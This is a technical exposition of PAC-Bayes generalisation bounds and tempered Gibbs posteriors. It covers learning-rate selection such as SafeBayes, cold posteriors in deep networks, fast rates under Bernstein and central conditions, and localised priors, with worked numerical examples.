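The bound holds for every ρ, so its inverse temperature can differ from the one in the Gibbs posterior. For the three classifiers from the first section, with their 50 training examples, the Gibbs posterior at λ = 100 has an average training error of 0.102 and a divergence of 0.73. With ε = 0.05 and λ = 100 in the bound as well, the certificate is 0.102 + 0.250 + 0.037 = 0.389. If the learner had fixed λ = 40 for the bound, the certificate for the same posterior would be 0.102 + 0.100 + 0.093 = 0.295. The predictor and its risk of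 0.139 are the same in both cases.

Changing λ in the Gibbs posterior changes the predictor, whose integrated risk would be 0.137 at λ = 40 and 0.147 at λ = 10. Alquier warns that when a bound is loose, the λ that minimises it is unlikely to predict well. The learner can avoid this by choosing the posterior's λ through cross-validation, with no correction, and certifying the result with a λ from the grid. Alquier and colleagues' sampler suits this approach because it starts from the prior and moves through a rising sequence of inverse temperatures, producing samples at many values of λ in a single run.

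### Ordinary Bayes and smaller learning rates

Multiplying a loss by 10 and dividing λ by 10 leaves the Gibbs posterior unchanged, so λ = n has no special meaning for a general loss. Under the log loss, λ = n gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Statisticians then write λ = ηn and call η the learning rate, which is unrelated to the optimiser step size of the same name. The temperature is T = 1/η. At the slow-rate optimum, η falls towards zero like √(d/n), up to logarithms, whereas Bayes' rule keeps η = 1.

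If the model is correct, η = 1 gives the posterior the right spread in large samples, but it may not if the model is wrong. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, illustrate this by estimating a mean with a normal model that assumes variance v when the true variance is v*. With a nearly flat prior, the posterior variance of the mean is v/(ηn), while the sample mean has variance v*/n, so the two match when η = v/v*. If the data have four times the assumed variance, the 95% posterior interval at η = 1 covers the true mean only about 67% of the time, and η = 1/4 corrects it. If they have a quarter of the assumed variance, the right value is η = 4, so the right λ for a misspecified model can be below or above n.

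In this example only the spread is wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, constructed a regression problem in which the predictions are also wrong. For each observation they toss a fair coin. On heads, x is uniform on [−1, 1] and y is Gaussian noise with mean zero. On tails, both are zero. The model contains polynomials of degree up to 50 and assumes the same noise variance at every x. The correct regression function, y = 0, belongs to the model and has substantial prior weight.

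As the sample grows, the posterior moves to polynomials of higher and higher degree and its squared-error predictions are poor, even though the points at the origin lie exactly on the correct curve. The ordinary posterior predicted well when it was fitted to the noisy points alone.

The cause is that the spread of a mixture of polynomials can vary with x, unlike that of any single member of the model. Curves that all pass close to the origin and disagree elsewhere give a predictive distribution that is narrow at x = 0 and wide away from it, which resembles the true noise. The mixture then has a lower log loss than the best single member, an effect that Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. This does no harm if only log loss matters, but it worsens squared-error prediction.

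Their remedy, SafeBayes, tries a grid of learning rates from 1 downwards. For each η, it goes through the data in order, computes the posterior from the first i − 1 examples, and averages the log loss on example i over that posterior. It then picks the η with the smallest total loss. A more conventional Bayesian criterion averages the densities before taking the logarithm, but in their experiments this tends to choose an η close to 1.

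Suppose two equally weighted parameters give an outcome densities of 0.9 and 0.1. The log loss of the averaged density is 0.69, and the average of the two log losses is 1.20. If both parameters give 0.5, both criteria are 0.69. SafeBayes uses the average of the log losses, which estimates the integrated risk, so it penalises a posterior whose parameters give the outcome different densities.

In the polynomial example with 100 observations, SafeBayes chose η of about 0.4 and predicted well. Across the paper's other experiments, it had a much lower squared error than ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong and was hardly worse when the model was right. According to the paper, whether ordinary Bayes fails in this way on real data needs further study.

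### Other rules for the learning rate

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other rules, proposed by Holmes and Walker, by Lyddon and colleagues, and by Syring and Martin. The rules have different aims.

| Rule | Target | How it sets η |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | Risk | Minimises the cumulative log loss of a random draw |
| Holmes and Walker | Information matching | Equates the expected information gain with what ordinary Bayes would gain if the model were correct |
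| Lyddon and colleagues | Information matching | Matches the large-sample posterior to the distribution of a bootstrap that allows for a wrong model |
| Syring and Martin | Coverage | Adjusts η until 95% credible regions contain the fitted parameter in 95% of bootstrap samples |

Wu and Martin compared the four rules mainly by coverage. In a linear regression whose noise level depended on the inputs, all four did well under mild misspecification, but only Syring and Martin's rule kept its nominal coverage under severe misspecification. The mean squared error was nearly the same for all four. With heavy-tailed noise, the choice of rule made little difference.

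Their last experiment used a true Gibbs posterior to estimate the threshold on a medical measurement that best separates patients who feel better from those who do not. With a severely misspecified logistic model, none of the rules gave acceptable coverage. A Gibbs posterior based on the 0-1 loss, with Syring and Martin's η, reached 95% coverage. SafeBayes chose too large an η for this posterior, and its intervals were too short. The two information-matching rules could not be applied because they need a differentiable loss.

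These results compare the rules on coverage, so they favour Syring and Martin's rule, which aims at coverage. They do not show that it is the best rule for prediction, a question Wu and Martin left for later work. In the normal example, Wu and Martin cite a result that any η up to v/v* gives fast convergence, while correct coverage requires η = v/v*. Syring and Martin's rule also takes a lot of computation, since it refits the posterior on many bootstrap samples, and in 2020 it had no formal proof. For prediction, one alternative is to minimise WAIC, an estimate of out-of-sample log loss. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) reports that Carmona and Nicholls do this.

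### Cold posteriors

SafeBayes never considers a learning rate above 1. In deep networks such values often predict better. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled network weights from

exp(−U(θ)/T), where U(θ) = −Σ log p(y_i | x_i, θ) − log π(θ),

and averaged the predictions. At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and for T < 1 they call it a cold posterior. It is a Gibbs posterior with λ = n/T. Because the prior is also raised to the power 1/T, a Gaussian prior variance of ϑ² becomes Tϑ². Tempering only the likelihood leaves the prior as it was.

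Wenzel and colleagues tested ResNet-20, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs. At T = 1 the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Below T = 0.1 both accuracy and log loss improved markedly, and the average still beat the single network at T = 0.0001, which corresponds to λ = 500 million with 50,000 training images. For a text model that classified film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Many earlier papers had also used low temperatures, some of them by accident. Variational methods do the equivalent by giving the KL term a weight below 1, and Wenzel and colleagues list published weights from 1/2 down to 0.00001.

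Further experiments tested whether inaccurate sampling could have produced the effect. On small networks with synthetic data drawn from the prior, where T = 1 must be best on average, the sampler agreed closely with a more exact method, and cooling gave no benefit. Changing the batch size did not remove the effect on the real data.

The standard Gaussian prior was more suspect, because networks drawn from it assigned almost all images to the same few classes, and this effect grew with network size. Yet ResNet-20 did better at a low temperature for every prior variance tested.

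### Competing explanations

A wrong likelihood is one possible cause, for the same reason that η = 4 was right in the normal example. If the labels are less noisy than the model assumes, each label carries more information than Bayes' rule accounts for. With data augmentation, which trains on shifted or mirrored copies of each image, counting each image once can also give it too little weight. Wenzel and colleagues still saw the effect in a modified ResNet without augmentation or other departures from a proper likelihood, though they describe that experiment as slightly inconclusive. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites later evidence that the effect depends on the architecture and that augmentation does not explain it in every model.

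Recent results on priors are also mixed. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) tests a tempered Bayesian version of a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to imitate its training data. The best temperature was below 1 for narrow priors and above 1 for wide ones. This fits the idea that cooling compensates for a prior that is too restrictive, but the target was a simple distribution with one peak.

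Variational approximations have a further cause of their own. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, study linear regression in which the prior and the noise variance s² are both correct. Let Σ be the exact posterior covariance and S the covariance of the best mean-field Gaussian. They prove that predictions at the training inputs have, on average, at least as much variance under S as under Σ. The size of the excess follows in two steps. Each mean-field variance is the reciprocal of a diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹, so tr(Σ⁻¹S) = d = tr(Σ⁻¹Σ). Substituting Σ⁻¹ = XᵀX/s² + I/ϑ², where the rows of X are the training inputs, gives

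average excess variance = (s²/(nϑ²)) (tr Σ − tr S).

The usual shortfall in the total variance of a mean-field fit thus reappears as excess variance where the data lie.

The excess can be large when inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose 100 inputs are always equal to one another, the prior variance is 1, and the data have reduced the exact predictive variance at a typical input vector of length 1 to 0.01. The mean-field variance there is 0.50. For a cold posterior, the mean-field fit keeps its mean and has covariance TS, so T = 0.02 matches the exact variance. For an input vector of length 1 at right angles to the data, the exact variance is still 1, and matching it requires T = 2. The best temperature therefore depends on where the predictions are made. This mechanism cannot explain the results of Wenzel and colleagues, who used sampling rather than a mean-field fit.

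*The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026) studies mean-field fits to linear networks with one hidden layer of M units. When M is large, the KL term outweighs the data, and at T = 1 the fitted network predicts as if it had seen no data. The paper tempers the likelihood with T = τ/M^c and derives the exact limits of the predictive mean and variance as M grows. The mean starts to depend on the data at c = 1/2, but the variance does so only at c = 1, where the mean is already the unregularised least-squares prediction.

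In the simulation, no choice of τ and c recovers both the mean and the variance of the exact posterior, which are 1.03 and 0.25 at a test input. A schedule with c = 1/2 can recover the mean, but the variance stays near its prior value of 0.5. A schedule with c = 1 can recover the variance, but the mean is then 2.05. It is not known whether cooling the prior as well would do better, or what happens with nonlinear networks.

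*Priors Matter* (2025) reports that lower temperatures also correlate clearly with better performance outside supervised learning, when Bayesian networks learn to play simplified Atari games. It also cites a theorem that tempering does not affect predictive performance under several conditions, including a large sample. This is plausible in a regular model, because with enough data the posterior is so narrow that narrowing it further hardly changes the predictions. Large networks are far from that regime. The evidence so far suggests that low temperatures help for several reasons, which differ between models, and no single temperature rule covers them all.

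### Why simple bounds are uninformative at low temperature

With λ = n/T, the deviation term λ/(8n) equals 1/(8T), which does not shrink with more data because n cancels. Even if the log loss were confined to [0, 1], this term would exceed 1, the largest possible loss, at every temperature below 1/8. At T = 0.0001 it is 1,250.

A separate, smaller λ in the bound removes this term, but the divergence remains. The Gibbs posterior does at least as well as the prior on the objective it minimises, so ∫ r_n dρ̂_λ + K(ρ̂_λ, π)/λ ≤ ∫ r_n dπ, and therefore

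K(ρ̂_λ, π) ≤ λ (∫ r_n dπ − ∫ r_n dρ̂_λ) ≤ λ

for a loss in [0, 1]. Inserting K ≤ λ into the gap at the best λ for the bound gives about √(λ/(2n)) = √(1/(2T)), which exceeds 1 for every T below 1/2.

The actual divergence can be much smaller than λ. In a regular model with d = 10 and n = 10,000, it is roughly (d/2) log λ, or about 92 nats at T = 0.0001, and the gap is about 0.07. But ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, and at one nat per weight the gap with 50,000 images would be 1.6. A bound above 1 is not evidence that a cold posterior predicts badly, because it would also hold for a network with no test errors. An informative bound at these temperatures has to use more facts about the trained network than the ratio λ/n, and later work on neural networks has found ways to do this.

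## When the rate improves from square-root to near-linear

The slow rate comes from the term λ/(8n), which allows for random fluctuations in each predictor's training error. Good predictors share much of this fluctuation, and the shared part cancels when we compare them. Suppose two classifiers have risks 0.20 and 0.21 and make the same mistakes, except that the worse one also errs on another 1% of inputs. With 10,000 training examples, each training error has a standard deviation of about 0.004, but their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.001. The true gap is ten times that, so the worse classifier almost always has the higher training error. If the two classifiers made their mistakes independently, the gap would be less than two standard deviations of the difference.

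### The Bernstein condition

Let θ̄ be a parameter with the smallest risk, and let U = ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ̄) be the difference in loss on a random example. Write Δ(θ) = R(θ) − R̄ for the excess risk and Δ_n(θ) = r_n(θ) − r_n(θ̄) for its empirical counterpart. The Bernstein condition holds if there is a constant C such that

E[U²] ≤ C Δ(θ) for every θ.

For the 0-1 loss with two labels, E[U²] is the probability that θ and θ̄ disagree, so the condition means that a classifier with nearly the lowest risk must make nearly the same predictions as θ̄. The constant is at least 1 here, because the excess risk cannot exceed the probability of disagreement.

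In rough terms, the rate is faster because the condition bounds the standard deviation of Δ_n(θ) by √(CΔ/n). A predictor with excess risk Δ can look as good as θ̄ only if Δ is not much larger than this bound, so Δ is at most of order C/n. Without the condition, the standard deviation can be of order 1/√n however small Δ is, and predictors with excess risk of that order can still look as good as θ̄.

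The proof needs an exponential version of the condition. Assume that the loss lies in [0, 1], and let X be either U or −U. For 0 < t < 2, the power series of the exponential gives

e^(tX) − 1 − tX ≤ X² (t²/2)(1 + t/2 + t²/4 + …) = t²X²/(2 − t).

Taking expectations and using 1 + a ≤ e^a,

E exp(t(X − E X)) ≤ exp(t² E[U²]/(2 − t)) ≤ exp(t² C Δ(θ)/(2 − t)).

With t = λ/n and n independent examples, this becomes

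E exp(λ[Δ(θ) − Δ_n(θ)]) ≤ exp(g(λ, n) Δ(θ)), where g(λ, n) = Cλ²/(2n − λ),

and the same bound holds with Δ and Δ_n exchanged on the left. If the loss differences are as large as M, the denominator becomes 2n − Mλ. In the slow-rate proof, the corresponding exponent λ²/(8n) was the same for every θ. Here it shrinks with the excess risk and vanishes at θ̄.

Alquier and colleagues call this exponential inequality the Bernstein assumption, but state it only after averaging both sides over the prior. Their proof requires it for each θ separately, because the next step divides the left side by the right side before averaging. Suppose the prior puts equal weight on two parameters, and the left side is 6 for both, while the right side is 2 for one and 10 for the other. Both sides average 6, so the averaged inequality holds, but the average ratio is 1.8, and the proof requires it to be at most 1.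 Their results for classification are unaffected, since the calculation above proves the inequality for every θ.

### The oracle inequality

From here we move g(λ, n)Δ(θ) to the left and continue as in the slow-rate proof. With probability at least 1 − ε, both of the following hold for every ρ:

(λ − g) ∫ Δ dρ ≤ λ ∫ Δ_n dρ + K(ρ, π) + log(2/ε),

λ ∫ Δ_n dρ ≤ (λ + g) ∫ Δ dρ + K(ρ, π) + log(2/ε).

The variational approximation ρ̃_λ still minimises the right side of the upper line over the family F, because replacing r_n with Δ_n only subtracts a constant. Combining the two lines as before gives

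∫ R dρ̃_λ − R̄ ≤ (1/(λ − g)) inf over ρ in F of { (λ + g) ∫ Δ dρ + 2K(ρ, π) + 2 log(2/ε) }.

If F contains all distributions, this is the bound for the Gibbs posterior. It requires g < λ, or equivalently λ < 2n/(C + 1). Within that range, λ can be proportional to n, and the bound has no separate fluctuation term to stop it from shrinking.

The choice λ = n/(C + 1) gives 1/(λ − g) = (2C + 1)/n, which is within 3% of the smallest possible value when C ≥ 1. For the finite class with 1,000 predictors, 10,000 examples and ε = 0.05, the bound on the excess risk at C = 1 is 0.0064, compared with 0.046 for the slow-rate bound.

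The cost of restricting the family has the same form as before. It is

(2/(λ − g)) inf over ρ in F of K(ρ, π_β), with β = (λ + g)/2.

When λ is proportional to n, the approximation keeps a rate of (d/n) log n if some member of F is within a multiple of d log n nats of the population Gibbs measure. In the example with two strongly correlated parameters, the best mean-field fit was 1.96 nats from its target. If the true risk has the same shape, this gap adds only 0.0012 to the bound at C = 1 and n = 10,000.

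### Linear classification again

For linear classifiers we can reuse the comparison distribution N(θ̄, σ²I), whose excess risk is at most 2cσ√d when classifiers with nearly the same direction rarely disagree. With the prior N(0, ϑ²I) and λ = n/(C + 1), the oracle inequality gives

∫ R dρ̃_λ − R̄ ≤ ((3C + 1)/(C + 1)) 2cσ√d + ((2C + 1)/n) [ d log(ϑ²/σ²) + dσ²/ϑ² + 1/ϑ² − d + 2 log(2/ε) ].

Setting σ = 1/n and ϑ² = 1/d simplifies this to

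((3C + 1)/(C + 1)) 2c√d/n + ((2C + 1)/n) [ d log(n²/d) + d²/n² + 2 log(2/ε) ],

so the rate is d/n up to a logarithm, which a sharper analysis can remove. The Gibbs posterior and all three Gaussian approximations satisfy this bound.

For d = 10, n = 10,000, C = c = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 0.052, compared with 0.40 for the slow-rate bound. The divergence from the prior accounts for more than nine tenths of the 0.052. Guaranteeing an excess risk of 0.10 takes fewer than 5,000 examples with the fast-rate bound, instead of about 250,000.

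The fast bound's advantage depends heavily on C. It is below 0.40 only when C is less than about 11. A better temperature had already reduced the slow bound to 0.22, and the fast bound is below that only when C is less than about 6.

The published corollary of Alquier and colleagues includes the reciprocal of the prior variance without a factor of 1/n, so for a fixed prior the bound would not tend to zero. That term comes from the divergence, and the proof divides the whole divergence by λ − g, so the term should be of order 1/n. With this correction, any fixed prior variance gives the intended rate of (d/n) log n.

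They also choose λ = 2n/(C + 2), closer to the upper limit, which gives 1/(λ − g) = (C + 1)(C + 2)/(2n). This is quadratic in C, while λ = n/(C + 1) gives (2C + 1)/n, which is linear. The two values are equal at C = 1, but at C = 10 the bound is about 1.13 with λ = 2n/(C + 2) and 0.36 with λ = n/(C + 1).

### Label noise and the margin condition

In classification, the constant C measures how noisy the labels are. Let p(x) be the probability of label 1 at input x, and suppose θ̄ always predicts the more likely label. Where θ disagrees with θ̄, it errs more often by |2p(x) − 1|. Therefore

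Δ(θ) = E[ |2p(X) − 1| · 1{θ and θ̄ disagree} ].

If p(x) always differs from 1/2 by at least τ, the excess risk is at least 2τ times the probability of disagreement, so the Bernstein condition holds with C = 1/(2τ). This assumption is the simplest case of Mammen and Tsybakov's margin condition. When labels are noise-free, τ = 1/2 and C = 1. C rises to 1.25 if the more likely label has probability 0.9 everywhere, and to 10 if that probability is 0.55.

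Alquier and colleagues remark that the margin condition follows if few inputs lie close to the boundary ⟨θ̄, x⟩ = 0. This is not sufficient on its own, because it doesn't constrain the labels. If every label is a fair coin toss, all classifiers have a risk of 1/2 and an excess risk of zero, but they still disagree with each other, so no finite C satisfies the condition, wherever the inputs lie.

Noise-free labels do not guarantee a small C either, because the best available classifier may be a poor one. Suppose the class has only two classifiers, one that always predicts 1 and one that always predicts 0, and a fraction (1 + h)/2 of the examples have label 1. The classifiers disagree on every input and their risks differ by h, so C = 1/h, even if the inputs determine the labels.

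The table compares the bounds for this class with the actual excess risk of the Gibbs posterior at λ = n/(C + 1). It uses n = 10,000, a uniform prior and ε = 0.05, and the slow bound uses the λ that minimizes it.

| Risk difference h | C | Slow bound | Fast bound | Actual excess risk, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.030 | 0.004 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.030 | 0.018 | almost 0 |
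| 0.01 | 100 | 0.030 | 0.176 | 0.003 |

For any fixed h, the fast bound eventually becomes tighter than the slow one as n grows. But at a given n, the fast bound exceeds h when h is below a threshold of order 1/√n, about 0.042 here. The bound is then useless, because no choice between these two classifiers can have an excess risk above h. The rate can therefore be fast for each fixed distribution but slow in the worst case over all distributions.

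### Rates in between

Labels often become gradually noisier towards the boundary, so p(x) reaches 1/2 and no positive τ exists. Suppose instead that P(|2p(X) − 1| ≤ t) ≤ At^q for small t. If θ and θ̄ disagree with probability D, we can choose t so that At^q = D/2. At least half of the disagreement then lies where |2p(x) − 1| exceeds t, so Δ(θ) ≥ tD/2, which is of order D^(1 + 1/q). This leads to a weaker form of the Bernstein condition:

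E[U²] ≤ C Δ(θ)^(1/κ), with κ = 1 + 1/q.

If p(x) crosses 1/2 at a steady slope and the inputs have a bounded density near the boundary, then q = 1 and κ = 2.

To find the rate, we repeat the proof with Δ^(1/κ) in the exponent. After division by λ, the fluctuation term is aΔ^(1/κ), where a = Cλ/(2n − λ). For κ > 1 we can bound it by a linear term and a remainder:

aΔ^(1/κ) ≤ Δ/2 + s, where s is a constant times a^(κ/(κ−1)).

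The remainder is the largest value of aΔ^(1/κ) − Δ/2 over all Δ ≥ 0, which calculus gives directly. *Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning* (2016) uses the same maximisation in a short proof about a related condition. The oracle inequality becomes

∫ R dρ̃_λ − R̄ ≤ inf over ρ in F of { 3 ∫ Δ dρ + (4/λ)[K(ρ, π) + log(2/ε)] } + 4s.

For d parameters, the complexity term is of order d/λ, up to logarithmic factors, and s is of order (λ/n)^(κ/(κ−1)). The two balance when λ/n is of order (d/n)^((κ−1)/(2κ−1)), and the excess risk is then of order (d/n)^(κ/(2κ−1)).

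| κ | Power of the excess risk | Order of λ | Order of the excess risk | At d = 10, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | n | d/n | 0.001 |
| 2 | 1/2 | n(d/n)^(1/3) | (d/n)^(2/3) | 0.010 |
| ∞ | 0 | √(nd) | √(d/n) | 0.032 |

The last row gives the slow rate, since every bounded loss satisfies the condition with power zero. The last column omits constants and logarithms. If we include them, the linear classification bound at κ = 2 and C = 1 is about 0.175, compared with 0.052 in the fast case and 0.22 for the tuned slow bound. Alquier notes that Catoni proved PAC-Bayes oracle inequalities with these intermediate rates for classification, and that no method can improve on the rates in the worst case.

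As a check, consider the two classifiers that always disagree, which satisfy the weaker condition with C = h^(−1/κ). Carrying this constant through the calculation gives an excess risk of order (C/n)^(κ/(2κ−1)), which equals 1/√n for every κ at the hardest value, h = 1/√n. As expected, the choice of κ does not affect the worst case for this pair, since κ is only a way of describing the problem.

### Which losses qualify

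The easiest case is a problem with no error. If R̄ = 0 and the loss lies in [0, 1], then U is the loss of θ, so U² ≤ U and the condition holds with C = 1.

For the squared loss, curvature takes the place of the margin. Suppose the labels and predictions lie in [−B, B] and the average of any two predictors is also in the class. Let D be the difference between the predictions of θ and θ̄. The average of these two predictors has squared loss exactly D²/4 below the mean of their losses and has risk at least R̄, so E[D²] ≤ 2Δ. The loss difference is at most 4B|D|, so C = 32B² works. Alquier presents a general version of this argument, due to Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, for strongly convex losses that change at most linearly with the prediction.

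The argument allows noisy labels and a wrong model, but it requires the class to contain the averages of its predictors. If the class contains only the constant predictions 1 and −1, and the labels are 1 or −1, the problem is again a choice between two predictors that always disagree. The constant C then grows without limit as their risks become equal.

The labels need not be bounded if the class contains the true regression function. In *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, Wang and Yang consider predictions in [−B, B] and noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance s². They prove an exponential inequality like the one above, with g(λ, n) = Lλ²/(2n) and L = 32B² + 4s². If B = s = 1, then L = 36, and λ must be below n/18 to satisfy g < λ.

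The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))) with labels of 1 or −1, is also curved, but its curvature fades as |f(x)| grows. Wang and Yang assume bounded outputs and label probabilities between τ and 1 − τ, and prove their inequality for predictors close to the best one, with L = 8/(τ(1 − τ)). We can get the second-moment condition for every predictor with outputs in [−B, B], provided the true log-odds function belongs to the class. The loss changes by at most |D|, and its second derivative is at least e^B/(1 + e^B)², so

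C = 2(1 + e^B)²/e^B.

This is about 19 for B = 2 and about 300 for B = 5, so a classifier that gives very confident probabilities may satisfy the condition only with a constant too large to be useful.

### The central condition

The upper line of the proof, which bounds true risk in terms of training error, uses only the exponential moment of −U. Van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, build their theory on this one-sided moment. Their central condition is

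E exp(−ηU) ≤ 1 for every θ,

for some fixed η > 0. By Markov's inequality, it makes the probability that θ beats θ̄ by more than A on a single example at most e^(−ηA).

For a loss in [0, 1], the calculation in the proof above gives

E exp(−ηU) ≤ exp(−ηΔ + η²CΔ/(2 − η)),

which is at most 1 when η ≤ 2/(C + 1). With η = λ/n, this is the same limit on λ as in the oracle inequality. Van Erven and colleagues prove that for bounded losses the implication also runs in the other direction, with different constants. They treat intermediate rates by allowing a right side of e^(ηs) with a slack s that shrinks as η does.

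Checking the central condition directly can give a wider range for λ than the Bernstein condition does. For the two classifiers that always disagree, the central condition holds exactly when η ≤ log((1 + h)/(1 − h)). At h = 0.1 this limit is 0.201, while the Bernstein condition gives 0.182. The difference is larger when the task is to predict a number in [−B, B] by a constant in the same interval, with half the squared error as the loss. Here van Erven and colleagues obtain η = 1/B² for every distribution of the data, while the constant from the averaging argument above gives only 1/(9B²).

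For unbounded losses, neither condition implies the other. With the log loss and a correct model, exp(−U) is the density ratio p_θ/p_θ̄, whose expectation is 1, so the central condition always holds with η = 1. The Bernstein condition can still fail. Suppose the model consists of Gaussian distributions with variance 1 and unknown mean, and the true mean is 0. At mean m, the excess risk is m²/2 and E[U²] is m² + m⁴/4. Their ratio, 2 + m²/2, is unbounded, so the Bernstein condition fails because distant parameters have very large losses, even though such losses ought to make those parameters easier to reject. Conversely, if the amount by which θ's loss falls below θ̄'s has a heavy, polynomial tail, the central condition fails even when the second moments satisfy the Bernstein condition.

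### Unbounded losses

The central condition ensures that a bad predictor is unlikely to look good by being lucky on a few examples. With an unbounded loss, a predictor can also look good because its failures are too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose θ has the same loss as θ̄ except with probability one in a million, when its loss is higher by a million, so its excess risk is 1. The central condition holds because U is never negative, but 99% of samples of 10,000 examples contain none of these failures.

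Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, rule this out with the witness condition, which requires that whenever θ has positive excess risk, a single training example reveals it with non-negligible probability. The condition is fairly weak and can hold for heavy-tailed losses. In their regression setting, for instance, it is enough that the second moment of the label given the input is uniformly bounded.

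The proof starts from the quantity −(1/η) log E exp(−ηU), a softened average in which very large losses have little effect. PAC-Bayes arguments bound this softened excess risk directly. In the one-in-a-million example, the softened excess risk is about 0.000001 at η = 1, far below the true excess risk of 1. Under the witness condition, the true excess risk is at most a constant times the softened one, provided η is strictly below the largest value the central condition allows.

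Under both conditions, Grünwald and Mehta recover the rates of the bounded case for Gibbs posteriors, including the intermediate ones. For a model of fixed dimension, they let λ/n shrink like n^(−(κ−1)/(2κ−1)), which matches the table above. They also prove a version for heavier tails under a condition weaker than the central one, but it bounds only the average over training sets.

### One-sided and two-sided conditions

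The exponential condition that Wang and Yang use is two-sided. It requires

E exp(ω(U − Δ)) ≤ exp(ω²LΔ/2)

for all ω in an interval around zero, both positive and negative. They contrast it with a one-sided condition of Syring and Martin, which in the present notation is

E exp(−ωU) ≤ exp(−aωΔ), for some a > 0.

The one-sided condition is a strengthened central condition. It follows from the two-sided condition, with a = 1 − ωL/2, when ω is positive and small enough. The converse fails because the one-sided condition does not limit how heavy the upper tail of U can be.

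The two conditions lead to different guarantees. The lower line of the oracle proof uses the exponential moment of +U to bound the training error of the comparison distribution in terms of its true risk. Wang and Yang point out that without this moment one has to analyse the empirical risk separately. In return, their condition gives a high-probability bound with only the true risk on its right side.

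On average over training sets, the one-sided condition is enough. For a fixed ρ, the expected value of Δ_n is Δ, so no lower line is necessary. With ω = λ/n,

E ∫ Δ dρ̃_λ ≤ (1/a) inf over ρ in F of { ∫ Δ dρ + K(ρ, π)/λ }.

Alquier proves the fast rate for the Gibbs posterior this way. In the linear classification example with C = 1, the average bound at λ = n/2 is about 0.025, about half the high-probability bound of 0.052.

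### What the data can show

Like the slow-rate oracle inequality, these bounds are not certificates. Even the upper line of the proof contains r_n(θ̄), the training error of an unknown predictor, but we can get around that. Since r_n(θ̄) is at least the lowest training error, with probability at least 1 − ε,

∫ R dρ − R̄ ≤ [ λ(∫ r_n dρ − min r_n) + K(ρ, π) + log(1/ε) ]/(λ − g).

A learner who knows a valid C and can find the lowest training error can compute this bound on the excess risk, but R̄ remains unknown. When R̄ is 0.2 and n is 10,000, the training error of even a single fixed predictor has a standard deviation of 0.004, which shrinks only like 1/√n. So in general a certificate for the risk itself cannot have a fast rate, although one for the excess risk can. Alquier notes that such certificates exist for the predictor with the lowest training error, and that the PAC-Bayesian case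 is a little more complicated.

The learner cannot confirm a value of C from the data either, because the condition must hold for every θ, including those whose excess risk is too small to measure. Suppose a classifier disagrees with θ̄ on 1% of inputs and has an excess risk of 0.001, so C is at least 10. With 10,000 examples, the difference in training error has a standard deviation of 0.001, as large as the excess risk itself. Even a learner who knows θ̄ therefore cannot reliably distinguish C = 10 from a much larger value. If the assumed C is too large, the bound still holds but is looser. Using 10 when the true value is 1 multiplies the complexity term by seven. If the assumed C is too small, λ may exceed 2n/(C + 1) for the true C, and the theorem then gives no guarantee, though the predictions may still be good.

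Near-zero risk is the exception, because the learner can compare every predictor with an imaginary one that never errs. The second moment of a loss in [0, 1] is at most its mean, so the upper line holds with C = 1 and R in place of Δ, with no assumption about the distribution. At λ = n/2 it gives

∫ R dρ ≤ 1.5 ∫ r_n dρ + 3[K(ρ, π) + log(1/ε)]/n.

For n = 10,000, a divergence of 53 nats and ε = 0.05, this certificate is 0.017 at zero training error, compared with 0.053 for the Hoeffding version. At a training error of 0.2, it is 0.317, which is worse than the Hoeffding version's 0.253.

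Empirical Bernstein bounds adapt between these cases by estimating the variance from the sample. For one fixed predictor with loss in [0, 1] and sample variance V, a standard form is

R ≤ r_n + √(2V log(2/ε)/n) + 7 log(2/ε)/(3(n − 1)).

With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.05, the gap is 0.0036 at a training error of 0.01 and 0.0117 at 0.2. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.0122 in both cases. PAC-Bayes versions add a divergence to the logarithm. They need no margin condition, but the improvement is large only when the variance is small, which for the 0-1 loss of a reasonable classifier means a low error rate.

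The learner can do better by applying the same idea to differences in loss. Fix a reference classifier θ_0 using other data, and let V(θ) now be the probability that θ and θ_0 disagree. No labels are needed to estimate V, so a learner with plenty of unlabelled inputs can measure it accurately. Repeating the Bernstein argument with θ_0 in place of θ̄, but keeping the second moment instead of bounding it by the excess risk, gives

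∫ [R − R(θ_0)] dρ ≤ ∫ [r_n − r_n(θ_0)] dρ + (λ/(2n − λ)) ∫ V dρ + [K(ρ, π) + log(2/ε)]/λ.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds R(θ_0) separately, and this bound has no divergence term because θ_0 is fixed. If the average disagreement is 1%, the learner has fixed λ = 0.7n in advance, and the other values are as above, the comparison adds 0.0135 and the reference adds 0.0136. The terms in r_n(θ_0) cancel, so the integrated risk is at most 0.027 above the average training error, about half the Hoeffding gap of 0.053. The reference term still shrinks only like 1/√n, but the divergence no longer multiplies it.

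## Complexity when parameters are redundant

For a regular model with d parameters, the fast-rate bound is of order (d/n) log n. The log n factor comes from the KL divergence between the posterior and a prior that covers the whole parameter space. A prior concentrated near the best parameter would give a much smaller divergence.

### Localised priors

Catoni's localisation introduces such a prior inside the proof. The exponential inequality behind the fast rate holds for each θ separately, so we can average it under any distribution that does not depend on the data. Catoni uses the population Gibbs measure π_β, proportional to exp(−βR) times the prior, which no learner can compute but which does not depend on the data.

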